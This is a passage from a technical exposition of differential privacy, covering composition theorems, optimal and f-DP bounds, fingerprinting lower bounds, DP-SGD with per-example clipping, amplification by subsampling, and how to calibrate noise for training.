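| Number of mechanisms k | Basic | Advanced, 2010 form | Advanced, mean term kε²/2 | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
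| 1,000 | 100.0 | 27.1 | 21.6 | 19.3 |

The last column gives the smallest total that holds for every set of k mechanisms, each with ε = 0.1, at the same failure probability. The derivation is below.

The 2010 form gives a smaller bound than basic composition when 0.526√k + 0.0105k < 0.1k. This simplifies to √k > 0.526/0.0895 = 5.87, or k ≥ 35. For the sharper form, the condition is √k > 0.526/0.095 = 5.53, or k ≥ 31.

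For any ε, the 2010 form wins when

k > 2 ln(1/δ′)/(2 − e^ε)².

For small ε the denominator is close to 1, so the threshold is about 2 ln(1/δ′), or 28 mechanisms at δ′ = 10⁻⁶. It rises as δ′ shrinks or ε grows, to 70 mechanisms at δ′ = 10⁻¹² and ε = 0.1, and to 224 at δ′ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.5. The threshold becomes infinite at ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because for ε at or above this value e^ε − 1 is at least 1, and the mean term kε(e^ε − 1) alone is at least as large as basic composition's total of kε.

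That limit comes from a loose bound on the mean loss. With kε²/2 as the mean term, advanced composition can give a smaller total ε than basic composition for any ε below 2. With the exact worst-case mean, kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), it gives a smaller total for every ε once k is large enough, because the fraction is always below 1. At ε = 1 this happens from k = 96, but both totals are then above 90, too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

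### The noise for a fixed budget

An analyst usually starts from a total budget and needs to know how much noise to add. Suppose the insurer wants to publish 1,000 counts under a total guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁶). Under basic composition each count gets ε₀ = 0.001, and the Laplace noise has scale 1/ε₀ = 1,000. Under advanced composition with the sharper mean term, ε₀ solves

166.2·ε₀ + 500·ε₀² = 1,

which gives ε₀ ≈ 0.0059 and a scale of about 169. The standard deviation of the noise on each count falls from about 1,400 to about 240. The 2010 form gives a scale of 172, nearly the same, because the mean term hardly matters when ε₀ is this small.

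If we write u for ε₀√k, the equation becomes 5.26u + u²/2 = 1, which no longer contains k. Its solution is u = 0.187, so at this budget advanced composition needs a scale of 5.35·√k, while basic composition needs a scale of k. Basic composition therefore needs the smaller scale for up to 28 counts, and advanced composition for 29 or more. For ten counts, basic composition needs a scale of 10 and advanced composition 17, so basic composition is the better choice.

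### Privacy as a hypothesis test

Kairouz and colleagues worked out how much of the advanced bound is slack. They began by restating differential privacy as a limit on a statistical test. An observer sees a mechanism's output and must decide whether it came from dataset D₀ or from its neighbour D₁. A false alarm is deciding for D₁ when the data were D₀, and a missed detection is the opposite error. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every decision rule, on every pair of neighbours, satisfies

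P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ

and the same inequality with the two errors exchanged. This is the usual definition rewritten. If S is the set of outputs for which the observer decides for D₁, the first inequality is the definition applied to the outputs outside S.

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an observer who accepts a false alarm rate of 5% can detect D₁ at most 5.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. At ε = 1 the limit is 13.6%.

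A mechanism's privacy region is the set of all pairs of error rates that some decision rule can achieve, and a larger region means less privacy. David Blackwell's 1953 theorem implies that if one mechanism's region contains another's, post-processing the output of the first can reproduce the output of the second. Randomised response with a leak of probability δ has the largest region that (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows, which also explains why k copies of it are the worst case for k-fold adaptive composition.

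### The optimal bound

To calculate the guarantee for k copies of randomised response, take δ = 0 and let l be the number of answers that point to D₁ rather than D₀. The total privacy loss is then (k − 2l)ε. The probability of l such answers is C(k, l)·e^((k−l)ε)/(1 + e^ε)^k on D₀ and C(k, l)·e^(lε)/(1 + e^ε)^k on D₁, where C(k, l) is the binomial coefficient.

For a given total ε*, the smallest valid δ is the amount by which the probabilities on D₀ exceed e^(ε*) times those on D₁, added up over the outcomes where they do exceed it. Setting ε* = (k − 2i)ε leaves the outcomes with l < i, and so

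δ_i = Σ_{l=0}^{i−1} C(k, l)·(e^((k−l)ε) − e^((k−2i+l)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k.

The composition of any k ε-differentially private mechanisms is ((k − 2i)ε, δ_i)-differentially private for every integer i from 0 to k/2, and with a smaller δ_i this guarantee would not hold for all such mechanisms. If each mechanism is instead (ε, δ)-differentially private, the total failure probability is 1 − (1 − δ)^k·(1 − δ_i).

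Setting i = 0 gives basic composition. For ten mechanisms at ε = 0.1, i = 1 gives a total of 0.8 with a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, far above a target δ of 10⁻⁶. The smallest total that meets this target is 0.9994, so basic composition's total of 1.0 is almost exactly right. All ten answers point to the correct dataset with probability 0.0016, which is too high to ignore at this δ. The probability that every answer points to the correct dataset first drops below 10⁻⁶ at 22 mechanisms.

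For 100 mechanisms, the optimal total ε at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is about 4.77. The failure probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ at a total of 4.6 and 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ at 4.8. The 2010 form gives a total 32% above the optimum for 100 mechanisms and 40% above it for 1,000. The sharper form gives totals 21% and 12% above the optimum, respectively.

These figures agree with a comparison in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2016). For pure mechanisms with a total failure probability of 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸), the 2010 formula gave a total ε about 30–40% above the optimum. The paper's introduction describes this as a saving of 30–40%, which is a slight overstatement, since removing a 40% excess lowers the total by only 29%. In the paper's plots, the ratio of the two totals seemed to settle at a constant, but it must rise again for very large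 k, because the mean term dominates there and the 2010 formula sets it at about twice the true mean.

The exact formula involves sums of very large binomial coefficients, so Kairouz and colleagues also derived a closed-form upper bound. It is the smallest of three expressions. One is kε, and another is the advanced bound with the exact worst-case mean. The third replaces ln(1/δ′) in the square-root term by

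ln(e + ε√k/δ′),

which is smaller when ε√k is well below 1. For the insurer's 1,000 counts under a total of (1, 10⁻⁶), the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 12.2 and the Laplace scale from 169 to 159. The exact optimal bound allows a scale of about 133.

The geometric mechanism, which the insurer might really use, attains the optimal bound. It adds whole-number noise z with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), a discrete version of Laplace noise. On a count that differs by one between neighbours, its privacy loss is always +ε or −ε, as in randomised response. Kairouz and colleagues prove that k such counts have exactly the worst-case region, so the optimal formula is exact for this mechanism.

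### Unequal privacy parameters

The insurer may want to spend more of its budget on some counts than on others. Murtagh and Vadhan extended the optimal formula to mechanisms with different parameters ε₁, …, ε_k. For pure mechanisms, the optimal total ε* for a failure probability δ* is the smallest value for which

Σ_S max{ e^(sum of ε_j in S) − e^(ε*)·e^(sum of ε_j outside S), 0 } ≤ δ*·∏ⱼ(1 + e^(ε_j)),

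where S ranges over all subsets of the k mechanisms. Each subset stands for one pattern of right and wrong answers in randomised response. When all the ε_j are equal, only the size of S matters and there are k + 1 different terms. When they all differ there are 2^k terms, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred mechanisms.

There is probably no fast way to compute the optimum exactly, because Murtagh and Vadhan proved that the problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, such as the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, and a fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The proof relies on the formula for the optimum, which depends on how many subsets have a sum above a threshold. An algorithm that computed it could therefore count the ways to split a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums.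 The problem is just as hard when every δ_j is zero and the ε_j add up to less than a small constant.

An approximation is much easier. Their algorithm rounds each ε_j up to a whole multiple a_j of a small unit, after which the sum over any subset is a whole number of units. It then fills in a table whose entry F(r, s) is the combined weight of all subsets of the first r mechanisms with a sum of at most s. If w_r is the weight of mechanism r, then

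F(r, s) = F(r − 1, s) + w_r·F(r − 1, s − a_r),

since each subset either omits mechanism r or includes it. This is the standard method for counting solutions to the knapsack problem. The result is never below the true optimum. It exceeds by at most η the optimum for a slightly smaller failure probability, e^(−η/2)·δ*, and the running time grows roughly as k³/η. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool with which researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they release from a dataset.

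The gain from optimal over advanced composition can be larger when the privacy parameters differ. For the earlier example of 100 counts at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 1, the optimal total at δ′ = 10⁻⁶ is 5.7, compared with 8.4 under advanced composition. Applying advanced composition to only the 100 equal counts gives 5.8, and adding the remaining count by basic composition gives 6.8, which achieves much of the improvement without a computer. Advanced composition gives a loose bound on the full list because the formula multiplies the contribution of the ε = 1 count by a factor meant for many small random steps, even though that count has no other large losses to average out against.

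### What "optimal" leaves out

The optimal bound is the smallest that can be proved from each mechanism's ε and δ alone. Most mechanisms are more private than randomised response with the same parameters, so an analyst who knows which mechanism ran can prove a smaller bound on the total privacy loss.

*Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2025) measures this difference with concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter ρ adds up under composition. It proves that the smallest ρ that holds for every ε-differentially private mechanism is ε·tanh(ε/2), slightly below the usual ε²/2, and that randomised response attains it. For the Laplace mechanism, ρ is ε + e^(−ε) − 1. The three values are within 4% of one another at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 they are 0.46 for the general bound, 0.50 for the usual bound and 0.37 for the Laplace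 mechanism. For 100 mechanisms at ε = 1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the usual bound gives a total ε of 102.6, which is worse than the 100 from basic composition, while the Laplace value gives 81.9.

The difference can be large at small ε too. The exponential mechanism randomly selects one option from a list, giving higher-scoring options higher probabilities. Its ρ is at most about ε²/8, a quarter of the general value, which halves the square-root term. A hundred such selections at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of about 2.8, compared with 4.8 under "optimal" composition.

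Stating the final guarantee as a single (ε, δ) pair also discards information. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that one pair cannot describe the privacy region of the composed mechanisms. After 100 rounds of randomised response at ε = 0.1, an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate detects the other dataset about 26% of the time. The pair (4.77, 10⁻⁶) is correct for these rounds, but on its own it would allow a detection rate of 99%.

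### Composition with more than one constraint

One remedy is to record more about each mechanism before composing. The 2023 paper adds the total variation η, the largest possible difference in any event's probability between two neighbouring datasets. At ε = 1, η is 0.46 for randomised response and 0.39 for the Laplace mechanism, so η distinguishes them. The paper proves an exact composition theorem for mechanisms that satisfy both an (ε, δ) guarantee and a bound on η.

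A bound on η is the same as a (0, η) guarantee, so this is a special case of composing mechanisms that each satisfy two (ε, δ) constraints. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) solves the general case with two constraints and shows that the worst mechanism randomly picks one of two versions of randomised response and reveals which one it picked. Suppose each mechanism satisfies both (0.3, 0) and (0.15, 0.02). The worst case then uses ε = 0.15 in three quarters of the rounds on average and ε = 0.3 in the rest. Over 20 rounds, the sum of the squared ε values averages 0.79, compared with 1.8 if we knew only that each mechanism was 0.3-differentially private.

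Cadir and colleagues compared the exact region for these parameters with the bounds from earlier theorems. Those bounds were close to the exact region after 3 rounds and much looser after 20. An exact result for three or more constraints has been conjectured but not proved.

As we add more constraints, we approach the full trade-off curve, which gives the lowest missed-detection rate for every false alarm rate. A guarantee stated as such a curve f is called f-differential privacy. An (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a curve made of straight lines, and a general symmetric curve is equivalent to a family of pairs. Cadir and colleagues fit one two-constraint curve below a given curve and another above it, then compose each to bound the true result from below and above.

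Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025) take a different approach to the full curve in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*. They represent a mechanism as a table whose two rows list its output probabilities on the two neighbouring datasets, and prove that these tables and trade-off curves carry equivalent information. Running two mechanisms on the same data corresponds to multiplying entries of their tables. The least private table for a given (ε, δ) is again randomised response with a leak. Their rules also cover programs that choose between two mechanisms at random, as long as the output reveals which one ran. If the output does not reveal this, the two mechanisms' curves are not enough to determine the combined curve, which also depends on which outputs the mechanisms share.

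Full curves also cause a difficulty that ε alone does not. The composition rule for curves is tight when the analyst fixes each mechanism's curve in advance, but an analyst may want to choose how private the next mechanism will be after seeing earlier outputs, as the budget rule for pure differential privacy allows. The natural counterpart for curves is to compose the curves of the mechanisms used so far and stop before the result falls below a budget curve. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) proved in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that following this rule can give less privacy than the budget curve promises.

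In one counterexample, an analyst runs a mechanism and then has two ways to continue, both built from Gaussian noise on random subsets of the data. The trade-off curves of the two continuations cross, so each reveals more than the other at some false alarm rates. Either continuation stays within the budget if the analyst commits to it beforehand. But an analyst who waits for the first output can pick whichever continuation reveals more in that case, and the combined curve then falls below the one the budget allows. Plain Gaussian mechanisms avoid this problem because more noise gives more privacy at every false alarm rate, so their curves never cross.

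### Why the square root cannot be improved

Knowing more about the mechanisms lowers the constants in these bounds but does not change their growth with √k. Murtagh and Vadhan note that even randomised response has a total ε that grows in proportion to √(k ln(1/δ)), so no composition theorem for general mechanisms can give a bound that grows more slowly. This does not rule out an algorithm that answers k queries with less error by not adding independent noise to each answer.

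Steinke proves that none can, in general. Suppose each of n people has k yes-or-no attributes, and an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm estimates the number of people with each one. If δ ≤ 1/(100n) and k ≥ 200(e^ε − 1)²·n, then for some dataset the root-mean-square error per count is at least

√k/(16(e^ε − 1)) or n/10, whichever is smaller.

The proof is a tracing argument: if the answers were more accurate than this, an attacker could use them to tell who is in the dataset. For each attribute j, draw a frequency p_j at random between 0 and 1, and give each person the attribute independently with that probability. Let a_j be the algorithm's estimate of the share of people who have attribute j, and let x_ij be 1 if person i has it and 0 otherwise. The attacker, who knows the frequencies p_j, gives person i the score

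Z_i = Σⱼ (a_j − p_j)(x_ij − p_j).

The score is high when the answers deviate from the population frequencies in the direction of that person's own attributes.

Once the p_j are fixed, the attributes of a person outside the dataset are independent of the answers, so that person's expected score is zero. If the estimated shares have root-mean-square error α, such a score is typically of order α√k in size, apart from a smaller term due to sampling.

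People in the dataset have higher scores on average because accurate answers must reflect their data. If the answers were exact, these scores would add up to n·Σⱼ(a_j − p_j)², which has an expected value of k/6. Steinke shows that with approximate answers, the total is still at least k/12 − α²k.

Differential privacy limits the difference between the two groups. Replacing person i by a stranger can change the distribution of the output only within the (ε, δ) inequality. The expected score of someone in the dataset is therefore at most about (e^ε − 1)·α√k, plus 2δk for failures. Adding this up over n people and comparing it with the accuracy requirement gives, up to constants,

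k ≤ n(e^ε − 1)·α√k, so α ≥ √k/(n(e^ε − 1)).

Multiplying by n turns the error in a share into an error in a count, of order √k/ε for small ε.

The idea comes from cryptography, where a fingerprinting code marks each copy of a digital product differently so that if several buyers combine their copies into a pirated one, the seller can still identify at least one of them. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) traces the history from Boneh and Shaw's codes to 2009, when Dwork and others first used related tracing schemes against private algorithms. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan then used the codes themselves to prove lower bounds for counting queries in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013). They also proved a partial converse, that any such lower bound implies the existence of an object similar to a fingerprinting code.

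The condition on δ is necessary up to a constant factor. If δ were much larger than 1/n, an algorithm could publish exact averages over a random sample of about nδ people. This algorithm would be (0, δ)-differentially private and accurate for any number of attributes. The condition on k is a by-product of the proof.

The theorem settles the rate but leaves a wide gap between the constants in the lower and upper bounds. For a firm of 450 employees, 1,000 counts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem implies that any private algorithm has an error of at least 19 people per count on some dataset. Laplace noise calibrated by advanced composition has a standard deviation of about 2,400, too large to be useful for such a firm. Part of the gap is the factor √(ln(1/δ)), which longer versions of the proof include in the lower bound. Both figures grow with √k, so quadrupling the number of counts would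 double them, provided the firm is large enough that the lower bound's cap of n/10 does not apply.

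## One step of differentially private gradient descent

A published count is one number, but a trained model has thousands or billions of parameters, and each may depend on every training record. Suppose the insurer trains a model to predict which claims will be expensive. The loss on a record measures how badly the model predicts it, and training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss small. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the records at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of the records in a small random batch instead. It multiplies the average by a learning rate η, subtracts the result from θ, and repeats with a new batch.

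### Where to put the noise

A model trained without noise can expose records directly. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta point out in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) that even a median does this. The median minimises the total distance to the data, and it is typically one of the data points.

The simplest remedy is to train as usual and add noise to the final parameters, but the right amount of noise depends on how far one record can move them. Good bounds on this distance exist for some convex problems. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, one record can shift the minimum only slightly. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (2016) proposes a method that treats the SGD code as a black box and adds noise only at the end.

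The loss of a neural network is usually not convex, so changing one record might lead training to quite different parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) that adding enough noise to the final parameters to cover the worst case would make the model useless. Adding noise at every step avoids this problem because the proof then only has to bound one record's effect on the sum of gradients at each step.

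### Origins of the method

Oliver Williams and Frank McSherry were the first to study gradient descent with noisy updates. In *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*, Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) added noise at each iteration of SGD and used disjoint batches. Each record is then used in only one gradient computation, so a person's privacy losses do not add up across steps, but training has to stop after a single pass over the data.

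Bassily and colleagues dropped the restriction to disjoint batches. Their algorithm draws one random record from n at each of n² steps, so it uses each record about n times. Sampling one record in n reduces the ε of each step by a factor of about n. Under advanced composition, the total ε over n² steps is about n times the ε of one step, apart from logarithmic factors, so the total stays close to the ε that one step would have without sampling. Under basic composition the total would be n times larger.

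Their proof assumes that no record's gradient is longer than a known constant. This holds for many simple convex models but not for neural networks, so Abadi and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping each gradient. They also used batches of many records and a tighter bound on the total privacy loss. Their algorithm is now called DP-SGD. According to *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), it is still the most widely adopted algorithm for training deep models with differential privacy.

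### The algorithm

One step of DP-SGD on n records works as follows:

1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability q. This is Poisson sampling.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient g_i of its loss at the current parameters.
3. Replace g_i by g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C), where ‖g_i‖ is its Euclidean length. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays the same.
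4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add an independent normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, qn.
7. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them. That would work poorly here because one record with a very large gradient could reverse the clipped average, changing it by up to 2C regardless of batch size. If we clip each gradient before averaging, adding or removing one record changes the average in step 6 by at most C/(qn). With an expected batch size of qn = 1,000, clipping after averaging would require 2,000 times as much noise.

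Step 6 divides by a constant fixed in advance, which is only post-processing. The actual batch size depends on who is in the dataset, so dividing by it would let one person's presence rescale everyone else's contribution. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, note that the batch size must stay secret unless a private mechanism releases it.

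Consider a model with two parameters, where n = 400 and q = 0.01, so the expected batch size is 4. Let C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, and suppose that sampling selects three records.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| C′ | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 1.2). If the noise is (0.7, −0.5), the noisy sum is (1.0, 0.7), and dividing by 4 gives (0.25, 0.175). The step therefore changes the parameters by (−0.025, −0.0175).

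Without clipping, the sum would have been (2.1, 5.2), so clipping shortened the sum and turned it by about 8 degrees. The noise changed the direction much more, because it is about as long as the sum in a batch this small. With a larger batch, the sum of the gradients can grow while the noise stays the same size.

### Sensitivity and the choice of neighbours

Removing record A from the batch changes the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. In general, adding or removing a record changes the sum by a vector of length at most C, so the sum has sensitivity C.

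Replacing a record can change the sum by twice as much as adding or removing one. If A's gradient were (−3, −4) instead of (3, 4), its clipped gradient would be (−0.6, −0.8), and the sum would change by a vector of length 2. The sensitivity under replacement is therefore up to 2C.

For a fixed batch, we can now apply the earlier formula for the privacy loss of Gaussian noise. The noise has standard deviation σC, so under addition or removal the worst-case loss is normal with mean

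ρ = C²/(2σ²C²) = 1/(2σ²)

and variance 2ρ. The clipping norm C cancels. Nor does the number of parameters appear, because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. Two neighbouring datasets give sums that differ along one line, and only the noise along that line helps to hide the difference. The noise in all the other directions carries no information about which dataset was used. The guarantee for a fixed batch therefore depends only on σ.

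Laplace noise lacks this advantage because it must match the L1 sensitivity. *Lap2* (2026) notes that when gradients are clipped to a Euclidean length, the privacy guarantee of Laplace noise weakens in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000. Clipping the L1 norm instead would discard far more of each gradient.

Under replacement, ρ is 2/σ², four times as large as under addition and removal, so restoring the original guarantee for a fixed batch requires doubling σ. Most software calculates ε for addition and removal, which is the right choice if the secret is whether someone's record is in the data. But an attacker may already know that a certain employee is in the insurer's data and want to find out what the record contains. The relevant comparison is then between two datasets of the same size that differ only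 in that record.

*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by attacking DP-SGD in a worst case where one record always has a gradient of length C, its replacement has the opposite gradient, and all other gradients are zero. After 500 training steps, an attacker could tell the two datasets apart more reliably than the ε for addition and removal allows. The measured leakage, with each estimate based on 25,000 runs, was close to the ε for replacement.

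Real data gave similar results in some settings. When the last layer of an image classifier was fine-tuned on 500 pictures, swapping one training picture for a specially chosen one could leak more than the addition-and-removal ε at high sampling rates. For a small network trained from scratch, swapping records did not leak more than that ε, and only inserting artificial gradients directly into training did.

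Converting a guarantee for addition and removal into one for replacement doubles ε, as in the pure case, and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. A direct calculation for DP-SGD gives a smaller bound. Some papers use a third relation, in which a blank record replaces a real one. A blank record has a zero gradient, so the sensitivity is again C.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. McMahan and colleagues describe versions in which a record is a single training example, a small group of examples or everything that one user contributed. If a record is one claim, the calculated ε applies to each claim but not to an employee who has made 50 of them. Clipping each employee's combined contribution to length C would make that ε apply to the employee.

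### What clipping and model size do to accuracy

The choice of C affects accuracy but not the privacy guarantee. A small C distorts the sum of the gradients by reducing the influence of records with long gradients. Raising C reduces this distortion but adds more noise.

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, derived the value of C that minimises the mean squared error of the noisy sum for a given batch. Let G be the sum of the original gradients of the records that are clipped, and let N be the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1. Unless the best C equals the length of one of the gradients, it satisfies

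C = N·G / (N·N + σ²d),

where d is the number of parameters. In the example, clipping affects records A and B, so G = (1.8, 5.6) and N = (0, 1.6), and the best C is 8.96/4.56, or about 1.96. If we double σ to 2, it falls to 0.85.

This suggests that stronger privacy calls for a smaller C, but in their fine-tuning experiments a larger C often worked better under strong privacy. The formula assumes fixed gradients, but in training the gradients change with the noise. A model that learns less well has more records with long gradients, and a small C suppresses those records. Rehn and colleagues found that this especially harms difficult examples and the classes in which they are common. Many papers nevertheless use the same C, often 1 or 0.1, for every task. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* tries to reduce the distortion from clipping by changing the shape of the region to which gradients are clipped,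 while keeping the amount of noise the same.

Every coordinate receives noise, so the typical length of the noise vector, σC√d, grows with the number of parameters d. With σ = C = 1 and a million parameters, that length is about 1,000. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be that long only if they all point the same way. *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022) notes that adding parameters can therefore make a privately trained model worse, which is rarely a concern in ordinary training.

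For convex problems in general, some dependence on d is unavoidable. Bassily and colleagues proved that their algorithm's excess loss, summed over all records, grows roughly as √d/ε, and that no (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

Large pretrained models often do better than this worst case suggests. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports that updating fewer parameters does not necessarily improve the result. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) offers a possible explanation, which is that the gradients of language models lie mostly in a few directions during fine-tuning. The noise is spread evenly over all d directions, so only a small part of it falls where the gradients are. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned a lot from public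 data. One such model reached 84.8% accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark at ε = 0.5.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a lower limit on σ for a single pass over shuffled data in M steps. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), an attacker who sees every noisy update can distinguish some pair of neighbouring datasets fairly well. For M = 1,000, the threshold is 0.27, and below it the attacker can keep both error rates at or below about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. Poisson sampling has the same limit up to a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially.

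### Amplification by subsampling

So far the guarantee assumes a fixed batch. Each person is usually absent from a random batch, and an attacker who does not know who is in it learns less from the output. Suppose M is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private under addition and removal, and we run it on a Poisson sample with rate q. The combined mechanism is then (ε₁, qδ₀)-differentially private, where

ε₁ = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)).

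The proof follows Steinke. Let x be a dataset that contains Bob, and let x′ be the same dataset without him. Draw a Poisson sample U from x′. To get a sample from x, add Bob to U with probability q. For any set S of outputs, let

A = P(M(U) ∈ S) and B = P(M(U with Bob) ∈ S).

The probability of S is then A on x′ and (1 − q)A + qB on x. For every possible U, the two inputs to M are neighbours, so B ≤ e^ε₀·A + δ₀. Therefore

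(1 − q)A + qB ≤ (1 − q + q·e^ε₀)·A + qδ₀ = e^ε₁·A + qδ₀.

For the other direction, the privacy of M also gives B ≥ e^(−ε₀)·(A − δ₀), and so

(1 − q)A + qB ≥ (1 − q + q·e^(−ε₀))·A − q·e^(−ε₀)·δ₀.

Now multiply both sides by e^ε₁, which is 1 − q + q·e^ε₀. The coefficient of A becomes

(1 − q)² + q² + q(1 − q)(e^ε₀ + e^(−ε₀)),

which is at least 1 because e^ε₀ + e^(−ε₀) is at least 2. The coefficient of δ₀ is at most q because ε₁ ≤ ε₀. Hence A ≤ e^ε₁·((1 − q)A + qB) + qδ₀, which completes the proof.

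Earlier papers used looser bounds, such as Bassily and colleagues' 2qε₀ for ε₀ up to 1. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, credit the first proof of the exact formula to a 2012 paper by Li and others, and show that no better formula holds for every mechanism. The worst case is randomised response to the question of whether Bob is in the sample. The answer is "yes" with probability 1/(e^ε₀ + 1) if he is not in the dataset, and exactly 1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1) times that probability if he is.

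People often summarise the result by saying that sampling multiplies ε₀ by q. McMahan and colleagues, for instance, give the guarantee as (qε₀, qδ₀). The true ε₁ is always larger than qε₀ when q is between 0 and 1, and the approximation is good only when ε₀ is small. At q = 0.01:

| ε₀ | qε₀ | ε₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |
| 1.5 | 0.0150 | 0.0342 |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.906 |

The approximation is about 10% too low at ε₀ = 0.2. The true value is 2.3 times the approximation at ε₀ = 1.5 and 18 times at ε₀ = 5. For large ε₀, ε₁ is close to ε₀ − ln(1/q), so sampling at a rate of 1% subtracts about 4.6 from ε₀ instead of dividing it by 100. An output that is e^ε₀ times as likely when Bob is in the batch can be strong evidence about him even though he had only a 1% chance of being included.

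Poisson sampling includes each person independently, so in the proof U has the same distribution whether or not Bob joins it. Including each person with probability q is not enough without this independence. Steinke gives the example of a scheme that uses everyone's data with probability q and nobody's otherwise. If the output shows that the mechanism used the data, it also reveals that Bob's record was in the batch, so sampling has not hidden it.

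The sampling method should also match the neighbouring relation. With batches of a fixed size m, someone else takes Bob's place when he is left out, so the natural relation is replacement. Balle and colleagues prove the same formula for that case, with m/n in place of q. Their proof method does not give as simple a bound for Poisson sampling under replacement.

### The guarantee for one step

The guarantee for one DP-SGD step comes from applying the amplification formula to a pair (ε₀, δ₀) that Gaussian noise with multiplier σ satisfies at sensitivity 1. For example, with q = 0.01 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition for Gaussian noise gives ε₀ = 0.2 at σ ≈ 16.3, so one step is (0.0022, 10⁻⁷)-differentially private. At σ ≈ 2.6, ε₀ is 1.5 and the step is (0.034, 10⁻⁷)-differentially private. Reducing the noise by a factor of about 6 makes the per-step ε about 15 times as large.

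A training run is an adaptive composition of such steps, because each step computes its gradients at parameters that depend on the earlier noisy sums. Clipping limits every gradient to length C whatever the parameters are, and each step uses fresh noise and a fresh sample. The per-step guarantee therefore holds for every possible history. The composition theorems bound the privacy loss from publishing all the noisy sums, and the final model is a function of those sums and the starting parameters.

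## Setting the noise with advanced composition

The results so far give the privacy guarantee for a known noise level. Someone planning a training run instead starts with a target (ε, δ), a sampling rate q and a number of steps T, and needs to find the noise multiplier σ.

In the forward direction, σ determines a pair (ε₀, δ₀) for one step on a fixed batch. Sampling turns this into (ε₁, qδ₀), and advanced composition over T steps gives

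ε = ε₁·√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₁²/2 and δ = qTδ₀ + δ′.

To find σ, we undo these steps in reverse order.

### The recipe

1. Split δ. Half goes to the composition theorem and half to the individual steps, so δ′ = δ/2 and δ₀ = δ/(2qT).
2. Solve the theorem for the per-step ε₁. The equation for ε is quadratic in ε₁√T, and its positive solution gives ε₁ = (√(2 ln(1/δ′) + 2ε) − √(2 ln(1/δ′)))/√T.
3. Undo the amplification. Solving ε₁ = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) for ε₀ gives ε₀ = ln(1 + (e^ε₁ − 1)/q).
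4. Apply the Gaussian rule, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ₀))/ε₀. If ε₀ is 1 or more, use the exact Gaussian condition instead.

The noise on each coordinate of the summed gradients then has standard deviation σC. The steps can be calculated in order with a pocket calculator, since none depends on a later result.

The equal split of δ is a convention. σ depends on each half only through the square root of a logarithm, so changing the split has little effect on it. In the first example below, giving the composition theorem between 10% and 90% of δ raises σ by less than 5%.

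### How the noise scales

For small ε, the recipe reduces to a single formula. Step 2 becomes ε₁ ≈ ε/√(2T ln(2/δ)), step 3 becomes ε₀ ≈ ε₁/q, and substituting both into step 4 gives

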